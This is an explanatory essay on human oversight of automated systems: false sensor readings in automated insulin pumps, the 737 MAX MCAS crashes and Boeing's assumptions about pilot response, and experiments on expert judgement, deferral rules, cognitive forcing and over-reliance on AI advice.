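The simplest safeguard is a finger-prick test. The FDA recommends one when the sensor's readings don't match the user's symptoms or expectations. Vandhna Sharma, the endocrinologist interviewed by WTOP, wants patients to confirm every low reading this way. They would then catch false lows they had no reason to doubt, but they would have to prick their fingers more often and would treat real lows slightly later.

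The FDA's rule works only if the user can notice her symptoms. Bruttomesso and colleagues report that 20% to 40% of people with type 1 diabetes have impaired awareness of hypoglycaemia. Altnickel's patient also had reduced awareness, which was one reason he received an automated system. A sleeping user cannot compare the reading with her symptoms either, and a real low can make her too confused to check. Pilots and plant operators rarely have to catch a fault that also impairs their judgement.

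Dose limits need no judgement from the user. A cap on extra insulin limits the damage from a falsely high reading, and a cap on how long the pump can stay off limits the damage from a false low. If the boy's pump could pause for no more than two hours, one false low would make him miss at most 1.2 units of insulin, enough to raise his glucose by about 72 mg/dL. But the cap would restart his insulin even during a real low that had lasted two hours. It also would not protect him from a sensor that reads low for days, because the pump can reduce the dose repeatedly without exceeding any limit.

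If the sensor's signal fails, an automated system can fall back on a preset rate of insulin while the user takes over corrections. If the pump fails, the user needs another way to get insulin. In an earlier fault, Tandem's Mobi pump wrongly detected a motor failure. MedTech Dive reports that this could stop insulin delivery and had led to four serious injuries. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* advised users to switch to a backup method, as their doctor had directed, and check their blood sugar regularly.

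A backup works only if the user has insulin and a pen or syringe to hand and remembers what dose to take. The out-of-the-loop problem is less severe here than for an operator who only watches, because users of hybrid systems still practise part of the task when they estimate carbohydrate at every meal. They get much less practice at setting their background insulin, which the algorithm adjusts, and might struggle with it after years of automation.

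Training therefore has to cover failures as well as ordinary use. Bruttomesso and colleagues recommend that everyone who looks after a patient, including new or temporary caregivers, know how to deal with faults and whom to call. They also note that little is known about how well older people with cognitive problems cope when a pump malfunctions. Everett and colleagues want doctors to ask about alarms at appointments and adjust the settings, which may help more than telling a tired patient to be more attentive.

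A second kind of measurement could spare the user some of the checking. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) authorised the first wearable sensor that continuously measures both glucose and ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. Rising ketones could reveal that a pump had withheld too much insulin even while the glucose reading looked normal, though probably only after some hours. Altnickel suggests adding pressure or temperature sensors, which might identify a compression low as it happens. Nobody has yet shown that this works in daily use.

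### Three hours in range against a night's sleep

The benefits of automated delivery are better established than the burden of supervising it. Randomised trials show improved glucose control, while the evidence on supervision comes mostly from surveys and single cases. Dosing by hand is also a heavy burden, because patients must make every decision themselves. About a third of the monitor-only users in the survey also had alarms several times a day. Automated systems can therefore produce more alarms and still reduce distress overall, as Bruttomesso and colleagues report. For most people with type 1 diabetes who can get and operate an automated system, the benefits seem to outweigh the burden.

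An extra three hours in range may look different to parents who are up on 12 nights out of 14. That figure is an average for the patient, and a trial that reports only glucose leaves out the hours that someone else spends watching. Pregnant women in a trial also had clinicians following them closely, and a family at home at night does not have that support. Researchers could record caregivers' sleep and the number of manual corrections alongside time in range. Doctors could then tell a family how much work a system is likely to leave them, and use that to choose between two systems with similar glucose results.

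## The Boeing 737 MAX flight control that acted on one sensor

In 2018 and 2019, flight control software on two Boeing 737 MAX airliners repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft. Both crashed within minutes of take-off, killing all 346 people aboard. The pilots fought the software, and the first crew did not know it existed, so automation bias explains little about these accidents. An insulin pump user usually has some time to notice when the pump acts on a falsely low glucose reading, but Boeing relied on pilots to correct the fault within seconds and gave them too little information and training to do so.

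### What MCAS was meant to do

Angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the air flowing towards it. If the angle becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 MAX has two sensors that measure the angle, one on each side.

A pilot raises the nose by pulling back the control column, which moves the elevators at the tail. The horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface in front of the elevators, tilts to hold the aircraft steady so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pulling. Pilots normally adjust the stabiliser, which is called trimming, with electric switches on the control wheel. If they use the two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor, they have to trim by turning a wheel by hand.

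Boeing found that the MAX's engines, which were larger than those on earlier 737s, tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. The controls must not become lighter as an aircraft approaches a stall, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilts the stabiliser to bring the nose down. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's account of the first crash, adds that MCAS made the MAX handle so much like its predecessor that pilots could switch without simulator training.

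The original version worked as follows:

1. MCAS could activate only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It used the angle of attack from one sensor. The left sensor supplied the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated.
3. If the angle exceeded a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser by up to 2.5°, which took about nine seconds.
4. If the pilot used the trim switches, the movement stopped or reversed, and MCAS reset.
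5. If the reading was still high five seconds after he released the switches, MCAS tilted the stabiliser again.

In a real approach to a stall, lowering the nose reduces the sensor's reading and ends the cycle, but if the sensor is stuck at a high reading, the cycle can continue indefinitely. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° nose-down from neutral, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit.

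On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted any nose-down electric trim. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active, because MCAS had to work even when a pilot was pulling back. Pulling back, a pilot's most natural response to a falling nose, therefore no longer stopped the stabiliser from moving.

### The crew that regained control

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX after repeated faults in the captain's speed and altitude displays. The replacement read about 21° too high, most likely because a repair company had miscalibrated it. A test after installation should have exposed the error. The engineer said the test had gone well but had not recorded the values. KNKT found that photographs supplied as evidence showed another aircraft's equipment.

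The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff and ran until landing 96 minutes later. The captain compared the displays, concluded that his own was wrong and gave control to the first officer. After the flaps came up, MCAS began to push the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat warned that the aircraft was diving, and the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold.

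The captain saw the stabiliser moving without any input from the crew. He treated this as a runaway stabiliser, a fault whose procedure pilots memorise, and used the cutout switches to disconnect the motor. When he later reconnected it, the nose-down movement returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

The crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find this solution. A third pilot was watching, and the captain knew that an engineer had just replaced the left sensor. The captain could consider the replacement when judging the situation, whereas MCAS had no record of it.

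The next crew did not benefit from what this one had learned. In the maintenance log, the captain reported disagreeing speed and altitude readings and a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the column feels, but he did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. An engineer in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft with the faulty sensor still in place.

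### Lion Air flight 610

The same aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning with 189 people aboard. The stick shaker started as the nose lifted, and the two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, but the controller's screen showed the figure the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer was not an independent check.

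When the flaps came up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for ten seconds. The captain pulled back the column in less than two seconds but trimmed the nose up only after the stabiliser had stopped moving. The crew then extended the flaps, which prevented MCAS from activating. They retracted the flaps again a few minutes later, and the cockpit recorder captured no discussion of why.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. For over five of those minutes, the captain countered it with the trim switches and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet. Meanwhile, the first officer looked for the unreliable airspeed checklist and then read it aloud. According to KNKT, the crew could not complete the checklist because it required steady flight.

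The captain then asked the first officer to take control, without telling him how much nose-up trim the aircraft needed. The trim scale in this table runs from 0, fully nose-down, to about 17. The trim was at 5.4 just before the first activation.

| Time after the first officer took control | MCAS active for | Trim afterwards | His pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not reported |
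| 21 seconds | 3 seconds | 2.9 | 65 lb (29 kg) |
| 33 seconds | 8 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb (37 kg) |
| 49 seconds | 4 seconds | 0.3 | 93 lb (42 kg) |

The first officer also used the trim switches, but mostly for a second or two at a time, whereas the captain had often held them for six. His pull eventually reached 103 lb, above the 75 lb that regulations allow for a brief two-handed effort. He told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK. The flight recorder stopped one minute after the handover, and nobody survived.

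### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX took off from Addis Ababa with 157 people aboard. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the flight from preliminary data. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5°, which was 59.2° above the right sensor's. The captain's stick shaker started, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed.

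Once the flaps were up, MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine seconds, and the captain reversed only part of the movement. He fully reversed the second activation, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first. The crew then discussed the cutout switches and used them, after far fewer activations than the Lion Air crew had experienced in October.

The switches stop electric trim in both directions, so the stabiliser stayed where it was and the pilots had to keep pulling. According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian preliminary report, the crew tried to trim by hand, but it did not work. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up electric inputs, which means someone had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft pitched down and crashed, killing everyone aboard.

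| | Lion Air, 28 October | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left sensor above right | About 21° | About 21° | 59.2° |
| Cutout switches | Used after 12 activations | Never used | Used after two, later reversed |
| Deaths | None | 189 | 157 |

The crew on the October flight regained control without knowing about MCAS, but this was hard. Even with a third pilot and useful background knowledge, they needed nearly four minutes. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but this was not enough because the aircraft was already badly out of trim.

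### The assumption that pilots would respond within seconds

Before airlines could fly the MAX, Boeing had to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, what would happen if the aircraft's systems failed. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Following FAA guidance, it assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. It expected them to hold the nose up with the column, use trim to relieve the force on the column and, if necessary, follow the runaway-stabiliser procedure.

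A "major" failure is allowed up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one up to once in ten million. The "major" rating also meant that Boeing did not have to do two detailed analyses that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. An assumption about pilots therefore determined how much protection engineers had to build into the equipment.

Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. But the tests left out the stick shaker and the other alerts that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing first limited MCAS to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, then raised the limit to 2.5° after low-speed flight tests. The NTSB reports that pilots re-evaluated the hazard in the simulator after this change, but KNKT says the tests never included the full 2.5°.

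Boeing's engineers and test pilots had also discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected pilots to trim fully back each time. If pilots trimmed back only partly, the error could grow. For example, if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5° and the pilot reverses only 1.5°, the aircraft is left 1° out of trim, and the next activation takes it to 3.5°. After another partial correction of the same size, a third activation takes it to 4.5°. If the pilot had never touched the switches, MCAS would not have reset, and the aircraft would have stayed 2.5° out of trim. Partial correction seems sensible but was worse than none, and nobody could have known this without knowing how MCAS worked.

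Both Lion Air captains responded within about three seconds of the first MCAS activation, but KNKT found that they were reacting to the force on the column and not to MCAS itself. The three-second assumption was roughly right about how fast a pilot notices a heavy column, but it badly underestimated how long it takes to work out the cause.

KNKT estimated that a sensor had failed about once per million hours on the MAX, more often than is allowed for a failure classed as "hazardous". The estimate is very rough because it is based on a single failure and an assumed total of flying hours. Over 17 years, Boeing had recorded 25 stick-shaker activations on 737s, mostly due to faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per ten million hours. The sensors were quite reliable, and the greater weakness was that one rare fault could now make the aircraft dive,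 with only the pilots able to stop it.

### What the pilots saw and what they had been told

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. A single bad sensor triggered a stall warning and alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. On the Ethiopian flight, it also triggered a general caution light. Each alert could lead a crew to a different checklist or to none, and no alert identified the stabiliser. The stall warning also contradicted other instruments, which showed a fairly level aircraft flying fast.

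MCAS also did not behave like the fault described in the runaway-stabiliser procedure. A typical runaway is continuous, but MCAS stopped when the pilot trimmed, then activated again after a pause. Pilots can often hear the trim wheel turning, but KNKT thought the stick shaker's noise might have masked the sound.

Neither the Lion Air pilots' manuals nor their training covered MCAS. In March 2016 Boeing proposed leaving it out, and the FAA agreed. Boeing argued that MCAS worked in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it and that existing procedures covered any failure. The last argument depended on pilots recognising which procedure applied, and that was harder if they had never heard of the system causing the failure.

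They also lacked an alert that Boeing had intended to be standard. On earlier 737s, this alert appeared when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. On the MAX, a software error made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

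Boeing could point out that the message required no action from the crew, and it would not have shown them that the sensor's readings were causing the stabiliser to move. The message might have helped more on the ground, because if the October captain had reported it, the engineer in Jakarta would have had a reason to examine the sensor instead of the air-pressure system.

Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian accident in March 2019. On 7 November 2018, the FAA had ordered a change to the flight manual that described the symptoms of a faulty sensor and told pilots to set the trim switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches but evidently reversed them later, when they could not trim the aircraft by hand. The failure to inform pilots was therefore worse in the Lion Air accident, while the Ethiopian accident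 shows more clearly how few options the procedure left pilots.

### Pilot skill and aircraft design

There is evidence that better flying and teamwork could have saved Lion Air 610. The first officer's training records include repeated remarks about difficulty handling the aircraft and poor situational awareness. Assessors had also told the captain to improve his teamwork. He did not divide the tasks clearly during the emergency, and neither pilot declared one, so air traffic control kept sending them new headings. The strongest evidence is that the first officer lost control within a minute of taking over from the captain, who had kept the aircraft flying for several minutes.

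The airline and its maintenance staff also share some responsibility. The South China Morning Post's *Indonesia's Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX* reports that investigators thought Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft after its earlier faults, and that 31 pages were missing from the October maintenance logs.

Investigators disagreed more openly about the Ethiopian crash. The Ethiopian final report, published in December 2022, gave only the activation of MCAS as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The NTSB took the unusual step of publishing its own comments, which Ethiopia had left out of the report (NTSB, 2022), and later repeated that the investigation had paid too little attention to human performance (NTSB, 2023). Key.Aero reported that French investigators also questioned the findings.

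That criticism is partly fair. An investigation should explain why a crew left the aircraft out of trim before using the cutout switches, and why someone later reconnected the motor, since other pilots could make the same choices. But evidence that a better crew might have survived does not make the design acceptable. US rules require that pilots be able to counter such a failure without exceptional skill or strength, and the NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that aircraft should limit the consequences of human error. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that neither crew had reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

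KNKT's findings cover design, training and maintenance. Indonesia's news agency Antara reports that the committee named nine contributing factors, beginning with the assumptions about pilots' reactions, and that its chairman thought removing any one might have prevented the accident. The factors were not equally easy to remove, because an airline can train one weak first officer, but the assumption about pilots applied to every crew that flew the MAX. In both accidents, the sensor fault and the repeated activations also came before the crew had a chance to make a mistake.

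### What Boeing changed

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24, while Boeing and the authorities worked on changes. The main changes fixed different steps in the process from sensor reading to action.

| Change | Stage it repairs | Likely effect on the earlier flights |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree | Acquiring and analysing data | No MCAS activation on any of the three |
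| MCAS activates only once per high-angle event | Selecting a decision | No repeated push after a pilot's correction |
| Pilots can always overcome its movement with the column | Carrying out the action | The Lion Air first officer could have held the nose up |
| The disagreement alert works on every aircraft | Analysing data, for crews and engineers | An earlier clue that a sensor was wrong |
| Manuals and simulator training cover MCAS | The pilot's own decisions and takeover | Probably faster recognition |

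Comparing the sensors helps most, because differences of 21° and 59° are easy to detect. With only two sensors, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it has to switch MCAS off. MCAS is then unavailable if the aircraft approaches a stall on the same flight. The comparison also misses the error if both sensors are wrong by the same amount, which could happen if one workshop miscalibrated both.

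The limits on repetition and movement protect against faults that the comparison misses. They don't depend on a correct reading or a pilot's diagnosis, and they give the crew time to think. A cap on an insulin pump's extra doses works the same way.

None of these software limits would have stopped the false stall warning or corrected the captain's speed display, because the bad reading reached both through other computers. With the same broken sensor, the aircraft would not keep diving, but the crew would still face conflicting alerts just after take-off, so the alert and the training still matter.

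The NTSB wanted changes beyond the MAX because the FAA was still using the same certification process for other aircraft. It recommended that manufacturers of all large US-certified airliners re-examine cases in which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time taking into account every alert the fault would produce. It also asked the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, and standards for systems that show pilots which action to take first. The FAA and the industry had already warned in a joint 2002 study that existing methods for assessing human error were not very satisfactory.

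## Ways to use an expert's own knowledge, tested by experiment

Boeing's simulator tests were too unlike a real sensor fault to show how pilots would respond. Better experiments can show in advance whether a person is likely to improve on a machine's output. In one study of emergency departments, a standard risk score made fewer mistakes than doctors overall, but the doctors knew something about their patients that the score did not capture. Getting such knowledge into the decision is harder. Designs that make people think before they accept AI advice reduced errors in the best-known experiment, but not in a later one.

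### How a less accurate expert can still add something

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of studies comparing experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas, and the formulas often did better. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, quote his later remark that no other controversy in social science had produced so many varied studies pointing so uniformly in one direction. Yet people still make most high-stakes predictions. One possible reason is that experts often have information the formula lacks, and Alur and colleagues developed a way to test whether they do.

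Their method is to group the cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart, then check whether the expert's judgements still predict outcomes within each group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risk score gives 200 patients with internal bleeding the same 30% chance of needing urgent treatment. A doctor examines them, admits half and sends the rest home.

| Doctor's decision | Patients | Needed urgent treatment |
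|---|---|---|
| Admit | 100 | 45 |
| Send home | 100 | 15 |

She makes 70 mistakes, because 55 of the patients she admits didn't need to stay and 15 of those she sends home did. A rule that sent all 200 home would make only 60. A researcher who counted mistakes, as in many of the comparisons that favour formulas, would therefore rate the rule above the doctor. But the patients she admits are three times as likely to need treatment as the others, so she evidently knows something that the score does not reflect. If 30 patients in each half had needed treatment, her decisions would have added no information to the score.

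The formal version uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together and is zero when they are unrelated. A group of cases counts as indistinguishable if, for every algorithm in a chosen class,

|covariance of the algorithm's prediction and the outcome, within the group| ≤ α

where α is a small tolerance. The next step is to calculate the same covariance for the expert. In the example, 22.5% of the patients were both admitted and in need of treatment. If the two had been unrelated, the figure would have been 15% (half of 30%), so the covariance is 0.075.

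Alur and colleagues prove that a prediction fitted to the expert's judgements within each group satisfies

squared error with the expert + 4 × covariance² ≤ squared error of any algorithm in the class + 2α

The squared error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Predicting 30% for all 200 patients gives an error of 0.21. Predicting 45% for those the doctor admits and 15% for the rest lowers it to 0.1875. The improvement, 0.0225, is four times the squared covariance between the doctor's decision and the outcome. The decision improves the prediction as an extra input, though it would be a poor replacement for the score.

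The proof covers only the chosen class of algorithms. An expert who passes the test may know facts that are not in the inputs, which is contextual judgement, or she may be using the same inputs in a way those algorithms cannot. In the second case, a better algorithm could eventually do what she does.

### Emergency doctors and patients with internal bleeding

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals between 2014 and 2018 with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The usual aid is the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts, such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. According to guidelines, doctors can safely send home patients who score 0 or 1.

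The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital within that time. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes.

| Who gets admitted | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those the doctor chose | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
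| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

Meehl's finding holds if accuracy is the only measure, since almost any cut-off on the score is more accurate than the doctors. But an unnecessary night in hospital lowers accuracy as much as a missed bleed does, and a hospital using a cut-off of 7 would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed care. When the comparison is limited to rules that catch 99% of the patients who needed care, the doctors avoided slightly more unnecessary admissions than the score did.

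To test whether the doctors knew anything beyond the nine inputs, the researchers grouped patients who were identical on all nine. This split 2,893 patients into 669 groups of about four on average, too few to establish much about any one group. Grouping patients by total score worked better, and the doctors' decisions predicted outcomes at most scores. The researchers then formed seven groups that a decision tree with up to three yes-or-no questions in a row could not usefully divide. In 724 patients set aside for testing, the doctors' decisions were related to outcomes within these groups, except in the group at highest risk, where the doctors had admitted everyone.

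Adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions lowered the squared error only slightly, from 0.144 to 0.136, and this difference could be due to chance.

The evidence that doctors have extra knowledge also has weaknesses. The score uses coarse categories, so a doctor who reads the exact haemoglobin value has information that the score leaves out, but an algorithm could be given that value too. A patient at home also cannot have an urgent procedure in hospital, which alone would create some link between admission and a bad outcome. Alur and colleagues reduced this problem by counting patients who returned, and they point out that a different specialist usually decides on the procedure. Their study is good evidence that doctors can improve on this score, but weaker evidence that they would improve on an algorithm with access to the whole record.

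### Choosing which cases a person decides

If doctors add information in some groups of patients but not in others, a hospital could use a rule learned from past cases to defer to doctors only where their judgement helps. For each of the seven groups, Alur and colleagues considered admitting everyone, sending everyone home or leaving the decision to the doctor. These three options give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible rules.

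A cautious rule admits every patient in the highest-risk group and leaves the other decisions to the doctors. It automates 7.6% of decisions and gives the same results as the doctors, but guarantees that nobody in that group goes home by mistake. A bolder rule leaves one group to the doctors and automates the other 86% of decisions. It has a sensitivity of 97.4%, against the doctors' 99.7%, and admits 53.6% of the patients who don't need to stay, against 77.0%. For every 1,000 patients, it would prevent about 136 unnecessary admissions and send home about ten more people who needed care. Alur and colleagues caution against using the bolder rule because guidelines call for a sensitivity of at least 99%.

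The bolder rule is hardly better than admitting everyone who scores above 2, which has a sensitivity of 97% and admits 57% of the patients who don't need to stay. The researchers also chose the bolder rule based on its results on the same 724 patients, so those results probably overstate how well it performs.

CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, applies the same idea to medical images. It uses past cases with a known AI score, clinician's opinion and true diagnosis to find the scores at which clinicians were more reliable than the AI. It then passes new cases with those scores to a clinician. CoDoC compares the likely accuracy of the clinician and the AI, whereas the bridge-inspection rule weighed the value of a person's finding against its cost.

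All such rules assume that clinicians will judge the deferred cases as well as they did when they saw every patient. But a doctor who sees only unclear cases gets less practice on ordinary ones, and she may read the unclear cases differently because she knows the AI deferred them. A hospital would need a live trial to detect either effect, since neither can be measured from records of past decisions.

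A more basic limit is that a deferral rule can use only the system's inputs. It can be trained to defer cases from a group of patients about whom doctors tend to know something useful, but it cannot detect that today's patient in another group told the triage nurse about a bleed that nobody recorded. Someone who knows such a fact needs a way to step in even when the system doesn't defer the case.

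### Making people think before they accept

A person who sees the machine's suggestion may accept it without using what she knows. Cognitive forcing means interrupting that quick acceptance so that she has to reason about the case. Doctors already use versions of it, such as checklists and a deliberate pause before settling on a diagnosis.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions on 199 crowdworkers, who are paid to do short online tasks. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested an answer with an explanation. On a quarter of the questions, its answer was wrong because it missed the main source of carbohydrate.

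In one forcing design, participants recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also showed the AI's percentage confidence when that confidence was low.

| Result | No AI | AI shown at once | AI with forcing |
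|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer recording an answer first over a simple delay. Showing the AI's confidence also made no detectable difference. These comparisons between single designs are weak because each participant tried only two designs.

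Overall accuracy barely changed, which suggests that forcing also made participants less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that they answered about 72% of those questions correctly if they saw the AI's answer at once, and about 67% with forcing. That is a loss of about five points, compared with a gain of 19 points when the AI was wrong. At those rates, forcing raises overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, but most tools in hospitals are wrong less often than that. Forcing could still be worthwhile there if accepting bad advice does far more harm than rejecting good advice.

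Forcing designs also take time. A 30-second delay on each of 100 images would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. Participants rated these designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted their system more did worse when the system was wrong. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the same tension in AI-assisted writing, where too little friction leaves people unengaged and too much can overload them or reduce their trust.

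Buçinca and colleagues also reported that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than it helped others, but this depends on the measure. When the advice was bad, both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy such thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The difference appeared when participants also had to choose the best replacement. The first group improved from 2% to 11% and the second from 3% to 6%, though the second group's improvement could be due to chance.

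*AI Watchdog* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a later experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, and they helped least among people who dislike effortful thinking. One plausible reason these results were worse than those for meals is that people who pause over a photograph of a meal can see the bread that the AI missed, but may have nothing to check a prediction of violence against.

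A set of five experiments with 731 participants, which *AI Watchdog* also cites, fits that account. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. The earlier experiments with heat maps showed that in medical imaging, an explanation often leaves the doctor with as much work as before.

### Replacing the verdict with evidence

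A system could also withhold its verdict and list the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, leaving the doctor to weigh it. The closest tests kept the verdict and added evidence against it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports that such evidence led people in some studies to spend longer on a recommendation and feel better informed, but in another study it only added mental work. Feeling better informed is a doubtful benefit, because it came with higher trust in the system whether or not that trust was warranted.

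Another design gives people part of the AI's solution and lets them finish it. *AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. Withholding part of the AI's reasoning may make people think, but it also gives them less to check.

### The effort of correcting a machine

Many systems let a person accept a suggestion with one click but require typing to reject it. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured the effect of this extra effort by asking 2,784 online participants to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. Half had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it.

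Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which contained an error. Participants who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they missed more errors, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and after statistical adjustment the two groups did equally well. The paper's abstract mentions only the missed errors, which makes the requirement look more harmful than it was.

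Perhaps some participants looked for the correct figure and found that the AI had been right. Others may have accepted a doubtful figure to avoid having to look. We can't tell from the average how common each response was, but the choice of design depends on whether it is worse to reject a correct figure or accept a wrong one. A hospital that asks doctors to justify every rejected alert, but never an accepted one, should expect fewer rejections, both mistaken and correct. For a treatment with serious side effects, it might be better to ask for a reason whether doctors accept or reject the alert.

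Money made no difference. Half the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 for finishing in the top tenth, and they were no more accurate, though the sum was small and most had little chance of winning it. The kind of error mattered a great deal:

| What participants had to recognise | Share who did |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented figure | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | 77% |
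| A figure that broke the reporting rules | 31% |
| A correct figure that looked wrong without specialist knowledge | 21% |

Participants caught most of the mistakes that a careful reader could find by comparing two numbers. They did badly on mistakes that required knowing how companies report emissions, and extra effort helps little without that knowledge. This is one reason to be careful about applying results from crowdworkers to engineers or doctors, who might catch many of the errors in the last two rows.

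Participants who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate because they missed fewer errors. Beck and colleagues suggest measuring such attitudes when choosing reviewers. But the AI was wrong in four of the seven scored tables, so scepticism was bound to help. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which could make them less accurate than other participants if the AI were right 95% of the time.

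### Practice with a machine that makes mistakes

Two recent experiments bear on Bertović's advice to include an aid's failures in training, although neither was a training programme.

Beck and colleagues made the AI either right or wrong on all of the first three tables. This had no meaningful effect on how well people checked the other seven. Participants may not have noticed all three mistakes, in which case they had less reason to become more careful.

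In the second experiment, reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short case descriptions, each with an AI diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers deliberately made the AI wrong in 11 of the cases. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated their trust in it. After each case, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost ten points.

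The participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of the 680 correct ones (16%). The rejections include 26 cases in which the participant did not answer within a 45-second limit. Feedback doesn't seem to have made them better at spotting mistakes. On the first wrong recommendation, before they had any reason to doubt the AI, 28 of the 68 participants accepted it (41%). They accepted an average of 51% of the ten that followed. This does not prove that feedback was useless, because the cases differed and some of the later errors may have been harder to spot.

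Participants trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, but still accepted half of them. Choudhury and colleagues suggest there may be a gap between what people report and what they do. A simpler explanation also fits the averages. Suppose half the nurses rate their trust in a wrong recommendation at 5 and accept it, while the other half rate it 3 and reject it. Average trust is then 4, lower than for a correct recommendation that nearly everyone rates 5, yet every nurse has acted in line with her own rating. To establish a gap, the researchers would have to show that individuals accepted advice they distrusted, which they acknowledge their analysis did not test.

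The pilot was also limited because its participants came from a commercial survey panel and nobody checked their professional licences. Most were nurses, who don't usually make a diagnosis alone. But the result is still a reason for hospitals not to use a trust questionnaire to judge whether staff will catch an AI's mistakes.

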